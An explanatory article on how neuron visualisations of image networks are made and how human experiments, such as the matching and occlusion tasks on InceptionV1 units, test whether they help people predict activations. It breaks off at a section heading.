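# Do neuron visualisations help people understand neural networks, and how can that be measured?

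## What is a neuron visualisation, and what is it supposed to tell a person?

A neuron visualisation is a picture, or a small set of pictures, that researchers use to show a person what one part of an artificial neural network responds to. An image network passes the pixels of a photograph through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the previous layer's output, and the last layer gives a score to every label on a fixed list ("Labrador retriever", "bell pepper"). People choose the photographs and labels used to train the network, but training determines what the numbers in between stand for, by adjusting the network's weights until the labels mostly come out right. Training does not produce a description of those numbers that a person could simply read.

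Neuron visualisations come in two main kinds. Natural examples are real photographs from a dataset that a given part of the network responds to strongly. Synthetic images, also called feature visualisations, are computed, usually starting from noise. The hope is that someone who looks at either kind will form an idea such as "this part responds to dog snouts", and can then predict how the part will respond to a photograph they have never seen.

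### Units, channels and activations

A small made-up filter shows what "activation", "neuron" and "channel" mean. It takes two neighbouring pixels in a row, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and subtracts the left value from the right. Negative results become 0, as they do in many networks. Sliding the filter along the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 0. Each of these outputs is an activation. The filter at one fixed position is a neuron, and its outputs at all positions together form a channel. The average over the channel, here 0.25, measures the response to the whole row. On a row that runs from light to dark, such as 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, every output is 0, so the filter responds to edges with the dark side on the left.

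Real image networks do this in two dimensions and in colour, with hundreds of filters in a layer. Studies in this field often use InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which learned to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. A "unit" can mean a neuron, a channel, or a direction in a layer, which is a fixed mixture of several neurons' activations. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) treats each channel as one unit and takes the average over all positions as its activation.

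The toy filter does not need a visualisation, because its two weights, −1 and +1, can be read directly as a picture that is dark on the left and light on the right. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) points out that, for any first-layer unit, the input of limited magnitude that activates it most is proportional to the filter itself. Looking at the weights helps much less from the second layer on. A filter there takes in the outputs of other filters, and a list of weights on those outputs does not look like anything, so one has to search for an image that activates the unit strongly.

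### Making a synthetic image

During training the photographs stay fixed and the weights change. To make a synthetic image, one freezes the weights and changes the image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, set out the steps. Start with an image x₀ of random pixels, feed it through the network and read off the unit's activation a(x₀). Then compute the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel got slightly brighter. Move every pixel a small way in the direction that raises the activation:

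xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

Here ε is the step size, which researchers choose by trial and error. They repeat the step until the activation passes a threshold or they reach a set number of steps, a method called gradient ascent. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used 2,560 steps for most of its images.

Without any constraints, this method drives the activation very high but produces a useless picture. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that strongly activates the "bell pepper" output of a network named CaffeNet. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but it looks like fine-grained static to a person.

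The toy filter illustrates why these patterns can appear. Given the stripes 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, it outputs 1, 0, 1, 0, which average 0.5, twice the average for the clean edge. A search that maximises only the average will therefore select stripes over an edge, even if no photograph ever contained such stripes. Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the patterns form in real networks, but that one contributor is the operations that shrink the grid of positions from layer to layer, which imprint a checkerboard on the gradient. They also think the patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a network mislabels them.

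The remedy is to make the search pay for unnatural-looking images:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

The expression selects the image x that makes the bracketed quantity largest. The first term, a(x), is the unit's activation, so the search favours images that activate the unit strongly. The regulariser, R(x), increases as the image becomes harder for a person to read. A common choice is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The factor λ sets how much the activation must rise to offset an increase of one in R(x).

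In the toy case, the clean edge has a total variation of 1 and the stripes have 4. With λ = 0.2, the edge scores 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 and the stripes score 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the edge has the higher score. With λ = 0.3, the edge's score drops to −0.05. A plain grey row scores 0, which is higher than both, so the best "explanation" of the unit is now a blank row.

The picture depends on a setting that researchers choose largely by looking at the results. *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022) reports trying several regularisers, all with λ at 10, because the plain method gave nothing insightful. Full-size images also show a milder form of the toy's second failure, because smoothing removes real edges along with the noise. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) points this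 out when arguing for a newer method, MACO. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) still starts from the basic formula.

Besides penalising roughness, one can shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that the search doesn't favour patterns that work only in one exact alignment. Olah and colleagues moved the image by up to 16 pixels, turned it by up to 5 degrees and resized it by up to 5 per cent. A learned prior is a much stronger restraint. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a second network has learned to generate realistic images from a code of 4,096 numbers, and the search adjusts the code instead of the pixels. The resulting pictures look far more natural, but Olah and colleagues warn that one may not be able to tell what came from the network under study and what came from the prior.

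Whatever the regulariser, gradient ascent ends at a single peak, and a unit may have several. For one unit, Olah and colleagues found that the plain method produced eyes and downward curves, rather like the top of a dog's head. They then made several images at once, adding a term that favours differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. Fur texture was therefore a better guess at what the unit responds to, and the natural examples broadly confirmed it (they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur).

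### History

The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at a particular angle and position. Erhan and colleagues applied the approach to artificial networks in 2009, calling it activation maximisation. Their networks were tiny by present standards and were trained on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 patches of natural photographs. Instead of using a penalty, they kept the overall magnitude of the pixel values constant by rescaling the values after every step.

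They also tried nine random starting images per unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. They found this encouraging because, if a unit's response has one dominant peak, showing that peak describes the unit well. Ten years later, Nguyen and colleagues treated the same behaviour as a defect. A unit in CaffeNet responds to both human and lion faces, and if every starting image leads to the same picture, a viewer learns about only one of them.

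Most of the regularisers date from the years in between, especially 2015 and 2016. The 2017 article by Olah and colleagues combined several of them and included an appendix showing every channel of GoogLeNet. The first controlled experiments with people tested the images from this article.

### Other displays

Instead of looking at synthetic images, a person can study a unit through real photographs. This involves running a large dataset through the network, sorting the photographs by how strongly they activate the unit, and looking at the top few, usually nine. One can also look further down the ranking to see what activates the unit moderately. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) included such photographs only as a baseline, but people did better with them than with the synthetic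 images.

Photographs that activate a unit can be ambiguous evidence of what it responds to. Nguyen and colleagues note that if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from the photograph whether the bird or the branch is responsible. Erhan and colleagues had already raised the related problem of how many photographs to keep and how to work out what they have in common. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a hard cut-off makes the display unstable, because many of the selected images only just pass it and a slightly different cut-off would bring in others. The paper's evidence is a set of proofs and a two-dimensional simulation, so it is less certain how much this matters with real photographs.

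Several displays try to reduce the ambiguity:

- Weakly activating images. Borowski and colleagues put the photographs with the lowest activations next to those with the highest, so that a viewer has a contrast to work with.
- Photographs with most of the content hidden. Zimmermann and colleagues blurred everything except the patch that matters most to the unit, and *NeuronEye* (2026) masks the regions that do not activate it.
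- Heatmaps. A method such as Grad-CAM, which *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes, marks the regions of one image that most influenced the score for one class.

A heatmap of this last sort is narrower in scope than the other displays, because it concerns one decision about one photograph, while a neuron visualisation is supposed to hold for photographs in general. The two can be combined, for instance in a tool that colours in the parts of a given photograph where a particular channel is active.

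Language models need a different kind of visualisation because text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), which cannot be adjusted gradually as pixels can. The visualisation is usually a list of passages from real text in which the unit was active, with the relevant words highlighted. An online textbook chapter, also titled *Feature Visualization*, mentions neurons that fired at the end of a line and others that fired inside web addresses. Researchers found these neurons by examining activations on the training data, so the passages are the text equivalent of natural examples.

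### Units that respond to several unrelated things

Some neurons respond to things with no common thread, unlike a neuron that responds to both fur on dogs and fur-like texture on a spoon. Olah and colleagues show one that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They are a problem for any display, because a viewer who happens to see only cats will form a clear but badly incomplete idea of the neuron, and a viewer who sees everything may not be able to form an idea at all. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons, so that each neuron takes part in several concepts. If that is right, the problem comes from choosing to study single neurons. Olah and colleagues similarly suggested that combinations of neurons might be better to study, though they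 admitted to having almost no clue which combinations to pick.

Researchers try to find those combinations automatically by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of one layer of the first. The sparse autoencoder learns to turn each set of activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild the original activations from that list. Each entry in the list corresponds to a direction in the layer. Because only a few entries may be active at a time, the training pushes each direction towards standing for one recognisable thing. Ideally, one entry would stand for cats and another for car bodies. Zhou and colleagues say that the method can reduce polysemanticity and often gives more interpretable units. It does not label those units, so a person who wants to know what a direction stands for still has to look at top-activating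 photographs or synthetic images, just as with a neuron.

### The claim about causes

Olah and colleagues argued for using optimisation even when a dataset already supplies real photographs, because it "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". Later experiments tested this claim. Olah and colleagues' captions, which Koop (2021) reproduces in *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, give two possibilities for what each unit detects: baseball or stripes, animal faces or snouts, clouds or fluffiness, buildings or sky.

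Zimmermann and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with a unit that responds to dogs' eyes. The photographs that activate it most will nearly all show whole dog faces, because that is where dogs' eyes occur, so a viewer could easily conclude that the unit responds to faces. Gradient ascent creates a synthetic image by adding whatever raises the activation. If a muzzle and ears don't raise it, the image should show little besides eyes.

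The argument holds fully only for a search without regularisation, which produces noise. Any regularisation that makes the image readable also brings back some properties of real photographs. Olah and colleagues place the methods on a spectrum, where stronger regularisation gives more realistic images at the risk of misleading correlations. For example, a generator that has only produced eyes as part of faces will probably add the face too.

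Zimmermann and colleagues share the worry about regularisers and add that one can learn rather little about a function from its peak. Most photographs activate a unit at a middling level, far from the maximum that the synthetic image represents. Even an image that perfectly isolated the cause would be useless to a viewer who could not interpret it. To check whether a viewer has understood what drives a unit, they propose asking the viewer to predict how its activation changes when a square of uniform colour covers part of a photograph. If the unit responds to eyes, covering a dog's eyes should sharply reduce its activation, while covering an ear should barely change it.

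## What would count as a visualisation being useful?

A study can test whether a picture has taught people anything by asking them what happens when a square covers a dog's eye, which is a fairly demanding question. It could also simply ask whether they find the picture clear. The table lists six things a study can ask for, roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest. The last column concerns a viewer who believes that a unit responds to dogs' faces when it responds only to their eyes.

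| What the study asks for | Example | Would this viewer pass? |
|---|---|---|
| A rating, or how sure the viewer feels | Is it clear what this unit responds to? | There is no wrong answer |
| A match | Which activates the unit more, this spaniel or this lorry? | Yes |
| A place | Which part of this photograph matters most? | Yes, if the parts are large |
| A description | What does the unit respond to? | Perhaps, if the marking is lenient |
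| The effect of a change | Which lowers the activation more, covering an eye or covering an ear? | Only by luck |
| A fault | Why does the network mislabel some of these photographs? | Hard to say, since this depends on far more than one unit |

Passing one test is therefore only weak evidence that someone would pass the next. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a matching trial in which the weakly activating photographs make it obvious that the unit doesn't detect corn. Knowing this is enough to choose the right image, although it is hard to describe what the unit does detect.

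A study can ask people both to describe what a unit responds to and to predict where it will activate, so that each answer checks the other. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people started an experiment on two units, one for bare tree branches and one for water. They saw five strongly activating photographs with each patch's activation printed on top, and wrote down what they thought the unit responded to. They then looked at ten images, half strongly activating and half random, and predicted whether the activation of 16 patches in each was low, medium or high. A vague description doesn't help much with predictions about particular patches. But the task took 25 minutes on average for two units, and the analysis left out people whose descriptions of both units were missing or very unspecific. Excluding them probably makes the result look better than it was, since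 a study should count failures to describe a unit.

The order in the table isn't strict. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that some units are hard to describe concisely even though their images share a fairly clear pattern, so someone could fail to describe a unit and still predict its activations well. A viewer might also notice a fault without being able to predict activations. For example, if a watermark appears in many of the images, the viewer can suspect that the network relies on watermarks.

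Conversely, someone who can predict a unit's behaviour perfectly may learn nothing about the network's mistakes, because the network may hardly use that unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, mention a neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict text. When Donnelly and Roegiest switched this neuron off, the network could detect sentiment almost as well as before. Researchers therefore need to test directly whether displays help people find faults, for instance by planting a fault in the network.

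### Real tasks and simplified tasks

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers largely relied on knowing interpretability when they saw it. They proposed sorting evaluations into three kinds:

- Application-grounded: the system's intended users do their actual job with it. If the system should help doctors diagnose a disease, then doctors diagnose patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing its explanations with ones that people have written for the same job.
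- Human-grounded: lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. This is cheaper, and many more people can take part.
- Functionally-grounded: nobody takes part. Researchers compute some quantity, such as how few features a model uses, and treat it as a stand-in for the quality of the explanation. This makes most sense once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in works.

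For a neuron visualisation, the real task might be helping an engineer find out why a network mislabels certain photographs. Every row of the table except the last describes a simplified task. Whether success at a simplified task carries over to the real one is an empirical question, which Doshi-Velez and Kim list as an open problem. They suggest filling in a large grid, with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method, to see which kinds of method work for which tasks. They admit this would be expensive, because every cell needs its own experiment in a real application.

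Two of their simplified tasks have become common. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the system's output. Matching is a version of this for single units, in which the person gets two photographs as inputs and a set of reference images as the explanation, and predicts which photograph activates the unit more. In counterfactual simulation, the person also gets the output and says what change to the input would produce a different, desired output.

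Researchers have since loosened the second definition. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a paper on language models, describes counterfactual simulation as predicting how a model behaves on an altered input, so the person no longer has to come up with the alteration. Zimmermann and colleagues based their occlusion task on counterfactual simulation and had participants choose between two given alterations, which made it practical to run the experiment with hundreds of people. However, someone who can tell which of two squares hides more of what matters might still be unable to think of a relevant alteration themselves.

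The result of either task needs something to be compared with. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had people make predictions before and after seeing explanations, and measured how much the explanations helped by the change in accuracy.

### Claims that can fail

An experiment is more informative if its result could have contradicted the claim being tested. Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability research makes too few claims that evidence could contradict, and that pictures make this worse, because a striking picture can make people feel they understand a network whether or not the picture is faithful to it. In their strongest example, many heatmap methods produced nearly the same map after researchers had reset all of the network's weights, so the maps can't have revealed much about what the network had learned.

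Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a claim in several steps. They start with the claim that neurons selective for one feature are the "foundation" of how a network functions. "Foundation" is so vague that no result could refute this. A more testable claim is that such neurons should exist if selectivity matters. This might turn out false, but finding a few of them proves little, since some would probably exist by chance. A better claim is that switching off selective neurons will lower the network's accuracy.

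The strongest predictions give the size of an effect and can be compared with those of a rival explanation. For example, if individual neurons detect curves, switching them off should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies on mixtures of neurons instead, switching off a direction that represents curves should lower accuracy more than switching off single neurons.

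"This image shows what the unit does" is too vague to disprove. An experiment could disprove the more specific claim that people predict activations better with synthetic images than with natural examples. Borowski and colleagues tested this claim and found that it did not hold.

Even a successful test of this kind covers only part of what people tend to assume from a picture. Leavitt and Morcos list three assumptions that pictures of single neurons encourage: that the picture is representative of the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a clearly bounded part of the task, and that the neuron is representative of the network. Asking people to predict activations tests only the first, which can also be wrong. In an example that Leavitt and Morcos take from Ferenc Huszár, a neuron responds to images of random noise, which look like static, but a search for its optimal input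 may end at a plain grey square.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies the same standard to newer work. It finds that claims based on methods that intervene on a network's internals are more often weakly to moderately falsifiable. It argues that claims about the cause of a fault need a stable unit, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure, and that current methods are structurally limited in meeting these requirements.

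### Why ratings are weak evidence

A rating can't fail in this sense, because nobody checks it against anything. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* contains a careful example. The researchers rated 640 visualisations per layer of an image network, without knowing which showed single neurons and which showed directions found by a sparse autoencoder. They marked whether each one was interpretable, using "Yes" (1), "Maybe" (0.5) or "No" (0), and added a brief explanation. Because the researchers might have been biased, 16 undergraduate and graduate students without specialist knowledge also rated visualisations, for about two hours each. Both groups gave the directions higher scores than the neurons at every layer.

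This is good evidence that the directions look clearer to people. However, a "Yes" only means that the rater had formed an idea, and the raters never had to apply their ideas to new images. The viewer who mistakes eyes for faces would have answered "Yes", and so would someone who saw only the cats in a polysemantic unit's images. The displays also included class labels, so a rater may sometimes have got the idea from the label rather than the pictures.

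A slightly stronger test than a rating is whether different raters describe the images similarly. Zhou and colleagues had four people and two AI models look at sets of four generated images for each of 100 directions, score their clarity from 1 to 4 and describe in a few words what the images had in common. They then measured how similar the descriptions were. Agreement shows that the raters see similar things in the images, but all six could agree on "dog faces" and still be wrong about what the direction represents.

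Ratings can also be too low. Borowski and colleagues asked participants how intuitive the synthetic images seemed as explanations of photographs. The answers varied greatly and averaged neutral, although participants chose the right photograph in most trials of the main experiment. Some said they trusted their gut feeling more than further thought. In other settings people overestimate their accuracy, so we can't correct ratings by always adjusting them in the same direction.

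In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether ratings and simplified tasks predict performance on a real task. Participants looked at 24 photographs of plates of food. The question for each was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave an answer, which was wrong for a quarter of the plates. Its explanation was either four photographs of plates it treated as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Each participant who got explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session.

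In the simplified task, participants knew the true fat content and had to predict the AI's answer. The analysis included 183 people. In the real task, 102 people had to judge the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation and 18 had no help.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified task: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
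| Simplified task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preference reversed between the tasks. In the real task, most people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, which made them more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Accuracy in the simplified task did not predict this difference. The explanation people preferred in the simplified task did turn out to protect people better against those mistakes, but only running the real task could show that. The overall score is not very informative either. People with explanations got 74% right, against 68% for those who saw only recommendations, but accepting every recommendation would have scored 75%.

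Buçinca and colleagues think the results flipped because people have to study the explanation to do the simplified task, but can skim it and trust the AI in the real one. They also had 11 people do the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as in the simplified task. Perhaps talking made them think harder, but the sample was too small, and included too many graduate students, to establish that. The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. These studies tested explanations of a simulated system's decisions about food. They show that a ranking from ratings or a simplified task may not hold for a real task, but not which neuron visualisations are best.

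### Forced choice and the guessing formula

Many experiments on neuron visualisations use a two-alternative forced choice, in which participants must pick one of two options. Borowski and colleagues showed two photographs in the middle of the screen, one that activated the unit very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, with reference images at the sides. Participants clicked on the photograph they thought activated the unit strongly and, at the same time, rated their confidence from 1 to 3. They couldn't answer "don't know", so a cautious person and a bold person with the same knowledge should get about the same score. Doshi-Velez and Kim use the similar term "binary forced choice" for asking people which of two explanations is better. That question has no correct answer, and they regard it only as a basic check that an explanation seems reasonable.

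Since guessing alone gives 50%, the raw percentage makes people look more knowledgeable than they are. A simple model corrects for this. Suppose that a participant truly knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, and that a guess is right with probability c. The participant then gets all of the k known trials right, plus a share c of the remaining 1 − k. The total is k + (1 − k)c, which one can rearrange as

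accuracy = c + (1 − c)k

and solve for the share of known trials:

k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

With two options, c is 0.5. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiment reached 82% accuracy with synthetic images, which gives k = 0.32 / 0.5 = 64%. An accuracy of 60% gives k = 0.1 / 0.5 = 20%. Participants at 82% therefore give only about a third more correct answers than participants at 60%, but they know the answer in more than three times as many trials. k also depends on the number of options. With four options, c is 0.25, and an accuracy of 82% gives k = 0.57 / 0.75 = 76%.

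The model leaves out slips, where someone knows the answer but clicks on the wrong image. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* accounts for them by subtracting a lapse rate from the factor 1 − c. If people slipped in 2% of the trials where they knew the answer, that factor would fall from 0.5 to 0.48, and k would rise only from 64% to about 67%.

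A more serious problem is that trials may not divide into ones where people know the answer and ones where they guess. *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, a study of human vision, applies the same correction but expresses doubt that its usual justification holds for identification tasks. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold* contrasts the guessing model with its main rival, signal detection theory. In that theory, each photograph gives the viewer a more or less strong impression of fitting the references, and the viewer picks the photograph that gives the stronger impression. Someone could reach 82% this way with only weak hunches, without knowing the answer to any trial. It is therefore safer to use k to put scores on a common scale than to read it as a literal count of trials that people understood.

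Also, k does not measure what people learned from the visualisation. The 60% comes from participants in Zimmermann and colleagues' occlusion task who saw no reference images. Presumably some of them reasoned that a square over the main object matters more than a square over the sky, which is often right whatever the unit is. In such a task, one can replace c with the score of the group without references. If another group saw a display and got 70% right, the formula would give (0.7 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 25%, meaning that the display removed a quarter of the errors people make without it. Measured from chance, the same 70% would give 40%, half of which people would reach without the display.

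## Do visualisations help people predict what a unit responds to?

People get better at predicting which photographs activate a unit after seeing a visualisation of it. But in two experiments by overlapping groups of researchers, mostly at the University of Tübingen, synthetic images gave no clear advantage over ordinary photographs. In the first experiment, a matching task, participants did much better with photographs as references than with synthetic images. In the second, participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the copy that activates the unit more. Every kind of reference image helped a little, but none was clearly better than the others.

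Both experiments used units from InceptionV1, and both used the method of the 2017 article *Feature Visualization* to make the synthetic images.

### The matching task

Borowski and colleagues tested people one at a time in a darkened room. A standard trial showed two photographs in the middle, with nine reference images that strongly activate the unit on their right and nine that activate it very weakly on their left. The participant had to pick the photograph that strongly activates the unit, with no time limit. A green box then marked the correct photograph. Participants did not need to know what a unit is. The researchers told lay people that the images on one side were the "favourite images" of a computer program, and asked which photograph in the middle would be another favourite.

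Some trials were quite hard. For one unit in a middle layer, the strongly activating synthetic images contained eyes and earthy colours. The weakly activating ones also contained eyes, along with shapes that looked like limbs. The right answer was a photograph of a frog, which has eyes, limbs and an earthy colour, so it resembled both sets of references. In the first round of the experiment, eight of the ten participants answered correctly for this unit with synthetic references and nine did with natural ones, although each participant saw different photographs.

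To find the photographs, Borowski and colleagues ran the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set through the network and ranked them separately for each unit. In the standard version, the weakly activating photograph in the middle came from the bottom 20. Because of a small programming error, the strongly activating one came from places 91 to 110, which is still within the top quarter of one per cent. They chose such extreme photographs to make the task as easy as possible, so that the scores would show how much the visualisations can help at best.

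Ten people who were familiar with this type of network took part in the first round. They answered questions about 45 units with synthetic references, with natural references and with no references. They were right in 82 ± 4% of trials with synthetic references and 92 ± 2% with natural ones, where ± gives two standard errors, a rough range for the true average. Without references they were right close to 50% of the time, which is the rate expected from guessing. Nearly all of the improvement over guessing therefore came from the references, not from the photographs in the middle.

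The gap of ten percentage points means that participants made less than half as many mistakes with natural references (8%) as with synthetic images (18%). Corrected for guessing, the scores are 84% and 64%. On trials they got right, participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with natural references and said much more often that they were very confident. A few participants described the synthetic images as exhausting to understand.

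The second round had 23 participants and 80 units. It varied how many references people saw (one or nine of each kind) and whether these included weakly activating images. Zimmermann and colleagues later repeated the standard version online with 260 people, half of whom saw synthetic references and half natural ones. The table compares the results.

| Participants | References | Correct with synthetic | Correct with natural |
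|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experts in the lab | 9 strong, 9 weak | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| 23 people in the lab | 9 strong, 9 weak | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| 23 people in the lab | 1 strong | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |
| 260 people online | 9 strong, 9 weak | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% |

(The paper's abstract gives 65 ± 5% for the single synthetic image, and its main text gives 64 ± 5%.)

People predicted more accurately with natural references than with synthetic ones in every comparison. In the second round, a single photograph (73%) was about as useful as nine strongly and nine weakly activating synthetic images (72%). Showing more references helped with both kinds, as did adding weakly activating ones, but the extra images helped more when they were natural. Weakly activating references may help partly by letting people rule out the wrong photograph.

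The score for synthetic images is much less stable than the ranking. With the same display, it was 82% in the first round, 72% in the second and 65% online. The two lab rounds used different units, and the online version used only nine of the first round's 45, so it's hard to say how much of the drop is due to the people and how much to the units. I put little weight on the often-quoted 82% as a measure of how good synthetic images are.

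 The direction of the difference is much better supported, because it held for different people, different units and a different setting.

### Experts, lay people and hand-picked units

Borowski and colleagues expected experts to do better than lay people, but found no significant difference (p = 0.44). With only ten experts and 13 lay people, the study could have missed a modest difference. With synthetic images, experts who knew feature visualisation better did worse than the other experts in the first round and better in the second, which looks like noise. Both groups did better with natural references.

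They also checked whether the units that appear in publications are unusually easy, since critics had worried that researchers publish only their most appealing examples. Of the 45 units in the first round, nine were hand-picked for being interpretable, mostly from the appendix of *Feature Visualization*, and the other 36 were random. People did slightly better on the hand-picked units. The difference wasn't significant for synthetic images (p = 0.18) or natural ones (p = 0.59) separately, but it was when the two were analysed together (p = 0.035). So hand-picking probably makes a small difference, at least to scores in this task. Even on the hand-picked units, where synthetic images should have been most helpful, people did better with natural references.

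Individual units varied far more than these groups did. For some units that seemed to respond to clear object parts or shapes, all ten participants answered correctly with both kinds of references. For one unit, only four of the ten were right with synthetic references, while nine were right with natural ones. For another, these counts were reversed. Counts from ten answers per unit are noisy, but they suggest that the display that works better on average doesn't work better for every unit. Borowski and colleagues thought that units were hard when the references were very diverse, when what they had in common didn't match any familiar concept, or when the decisive feature was very small. They also said they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and didn't know how the participants had done it.

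### Was the comparison fair?

Natural references could have an unfair advantage, since participants had to judge photographs, and photographs look more like other photographs than synthetic images do. Borowski and colleagues raise this objection and reply that explanations of networks are mainly meant to cover how units behave on natural inputs, so a test should use natural inputs. This is a good reply if the aim is practical, because someone who wants to know which photographs will activate a unit should look at photographs. But it leaves open whether synthetic images contain less information about the unit, or contain it in a form that people find hard to apply to photographs.

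The synthetic images also activated their units about ten times as strongly as the natural ones did. To make the comparison more even, Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the search as soon as a synthetic image activated the unit about as strongly as a photograph does, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. Synthetic images seem to become readable only at activations far outside the natural range, which is a reason to doubt that they are a good guide to what happens within that range.

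*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) offers a possible explanation for the lower scores. It reports that, for units in the last layer of InceptionV1, synthetic images pass through most of the network along very different paths from natural images. If so, a synthetic image could activate a unit for reasons that have little to do with why photographs activate it. This explanation of the matching-task scores remains a conjecture, because Borowski and colleagues tested units from intermediate layers and did not measure whether people did worse on units for which the paths differ more.

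### Why matching does not test the claim about causes

On their project page, Borowski and colleagues explain that the matching task amounts to asking which of two photographs looks more like the strongly activating references. Viewers can judge this similarity without knowing what activates the unit, so someone who thinks a unit responds to dogs' faces when it actually responds to dogs' eyes can still choose correctly.

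The misleading correlations may even help participants with the matching task. Someone given natural reference images can match fur, ears, muzzles and grass as well as eyes, while a synthetic image that showed only eyes would give them one thing to look for. Because a synthetic image may leave less to match the better it isolates the cause, the results are compatible with the claim in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation separates causes from correlations. Borowski and colleagues treat their results as evidence against a closely related claim, that synthetic images capture more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. The task can't support that conclusion, because participants never had to tell a cause from something that usually comes with it.

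Zimmermann and colleagues say that comments on the first paper from reviewers and other readers, including Chris Olah, the first author of *Feature Visualization*, prompted the second. The new task changes the supposed cause directly, by comparing two versions of the same photograph that differ only in where the covering square lies. The breed of dog, the lighting and the background stay the same.

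### The occlusion task

The instructions to participants included an easy example. The references were synthetic images with fairly clear bird-like structures. A photograph of a bird, a dog and some water appeared beside them, and two copies appeared below it, one with a square over the bird and one with a square over the dog. The participant had to choose the copy that the machine would "favour" more. The references suggest that the unit responds to birds, so the right choice is the copy that leaves the bird visible. As in the matching task, participants gave their answer and their confidence with a single click.

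Zimmermann and colleagues placed the squares in this example by hand. In the main trials, a program tried all possible positions and made two copies of the photograph, one with the square where the unit's activation stayed highest and one with the square where the activation fell lowest. Suppose a photograph activates a unit at 10, and the two extremes are 9, when the square covers some grass, and 4, when it covers a dog's head. The correct answer is the copy with the covered grass. The relative activation difference is the gap between the two copies' activations divided by the original's activation, which here is (9 − 4) / 10 = 0.5.

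Each participant saw only one of five kinds of references:

- Synthetic: nine synthetic images of the unit.
- Natural: nine photographs that activate the unit strongly.
- Mixed: five photographs and four synthetic images, in case the two kinds complement each other. *Feature Visualization* had suggested combining them, and researchers often do so in practice.
- Blurred: the same photographs as in the natural condition, with everything blurred except the patch that matters most to the unit. These should be particularly helpful, since they point directly to the important part.
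- None: no references, so that participants had to rely on the photograph itself.

The experiment covered 18 randomly chosen units, two from each of nine layers, and ten sets of photographs. Unlike the standard matching task, it included no weakly activating references.

Of the 323 people who took part through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, the analysis used 250, or 50 per condition. Each answered 18 main trials, without feedback. Crowd workers may click through an experiment to get paid, so Zimmermann and colleagues fixed five checks before they collected the data:

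- Workers had to get a block of four practice trials entirely right within five attempts. (This did not apply to people without references, for whom the practice trials had no obvious answer.)
- They had to answer at least two of three very easy trials correctly, which were hidden among the main ones.
- They could not choose the same side every time.
- They had to spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions, or 15 without references.
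- They had to take between 90 and 900 seconds for the whole experiment, with a minimum of 40 seconds for those without references.

If someone failed a check, the researchers discarded their answers and offered the place to another worker.

### What people could predict about covered photographs

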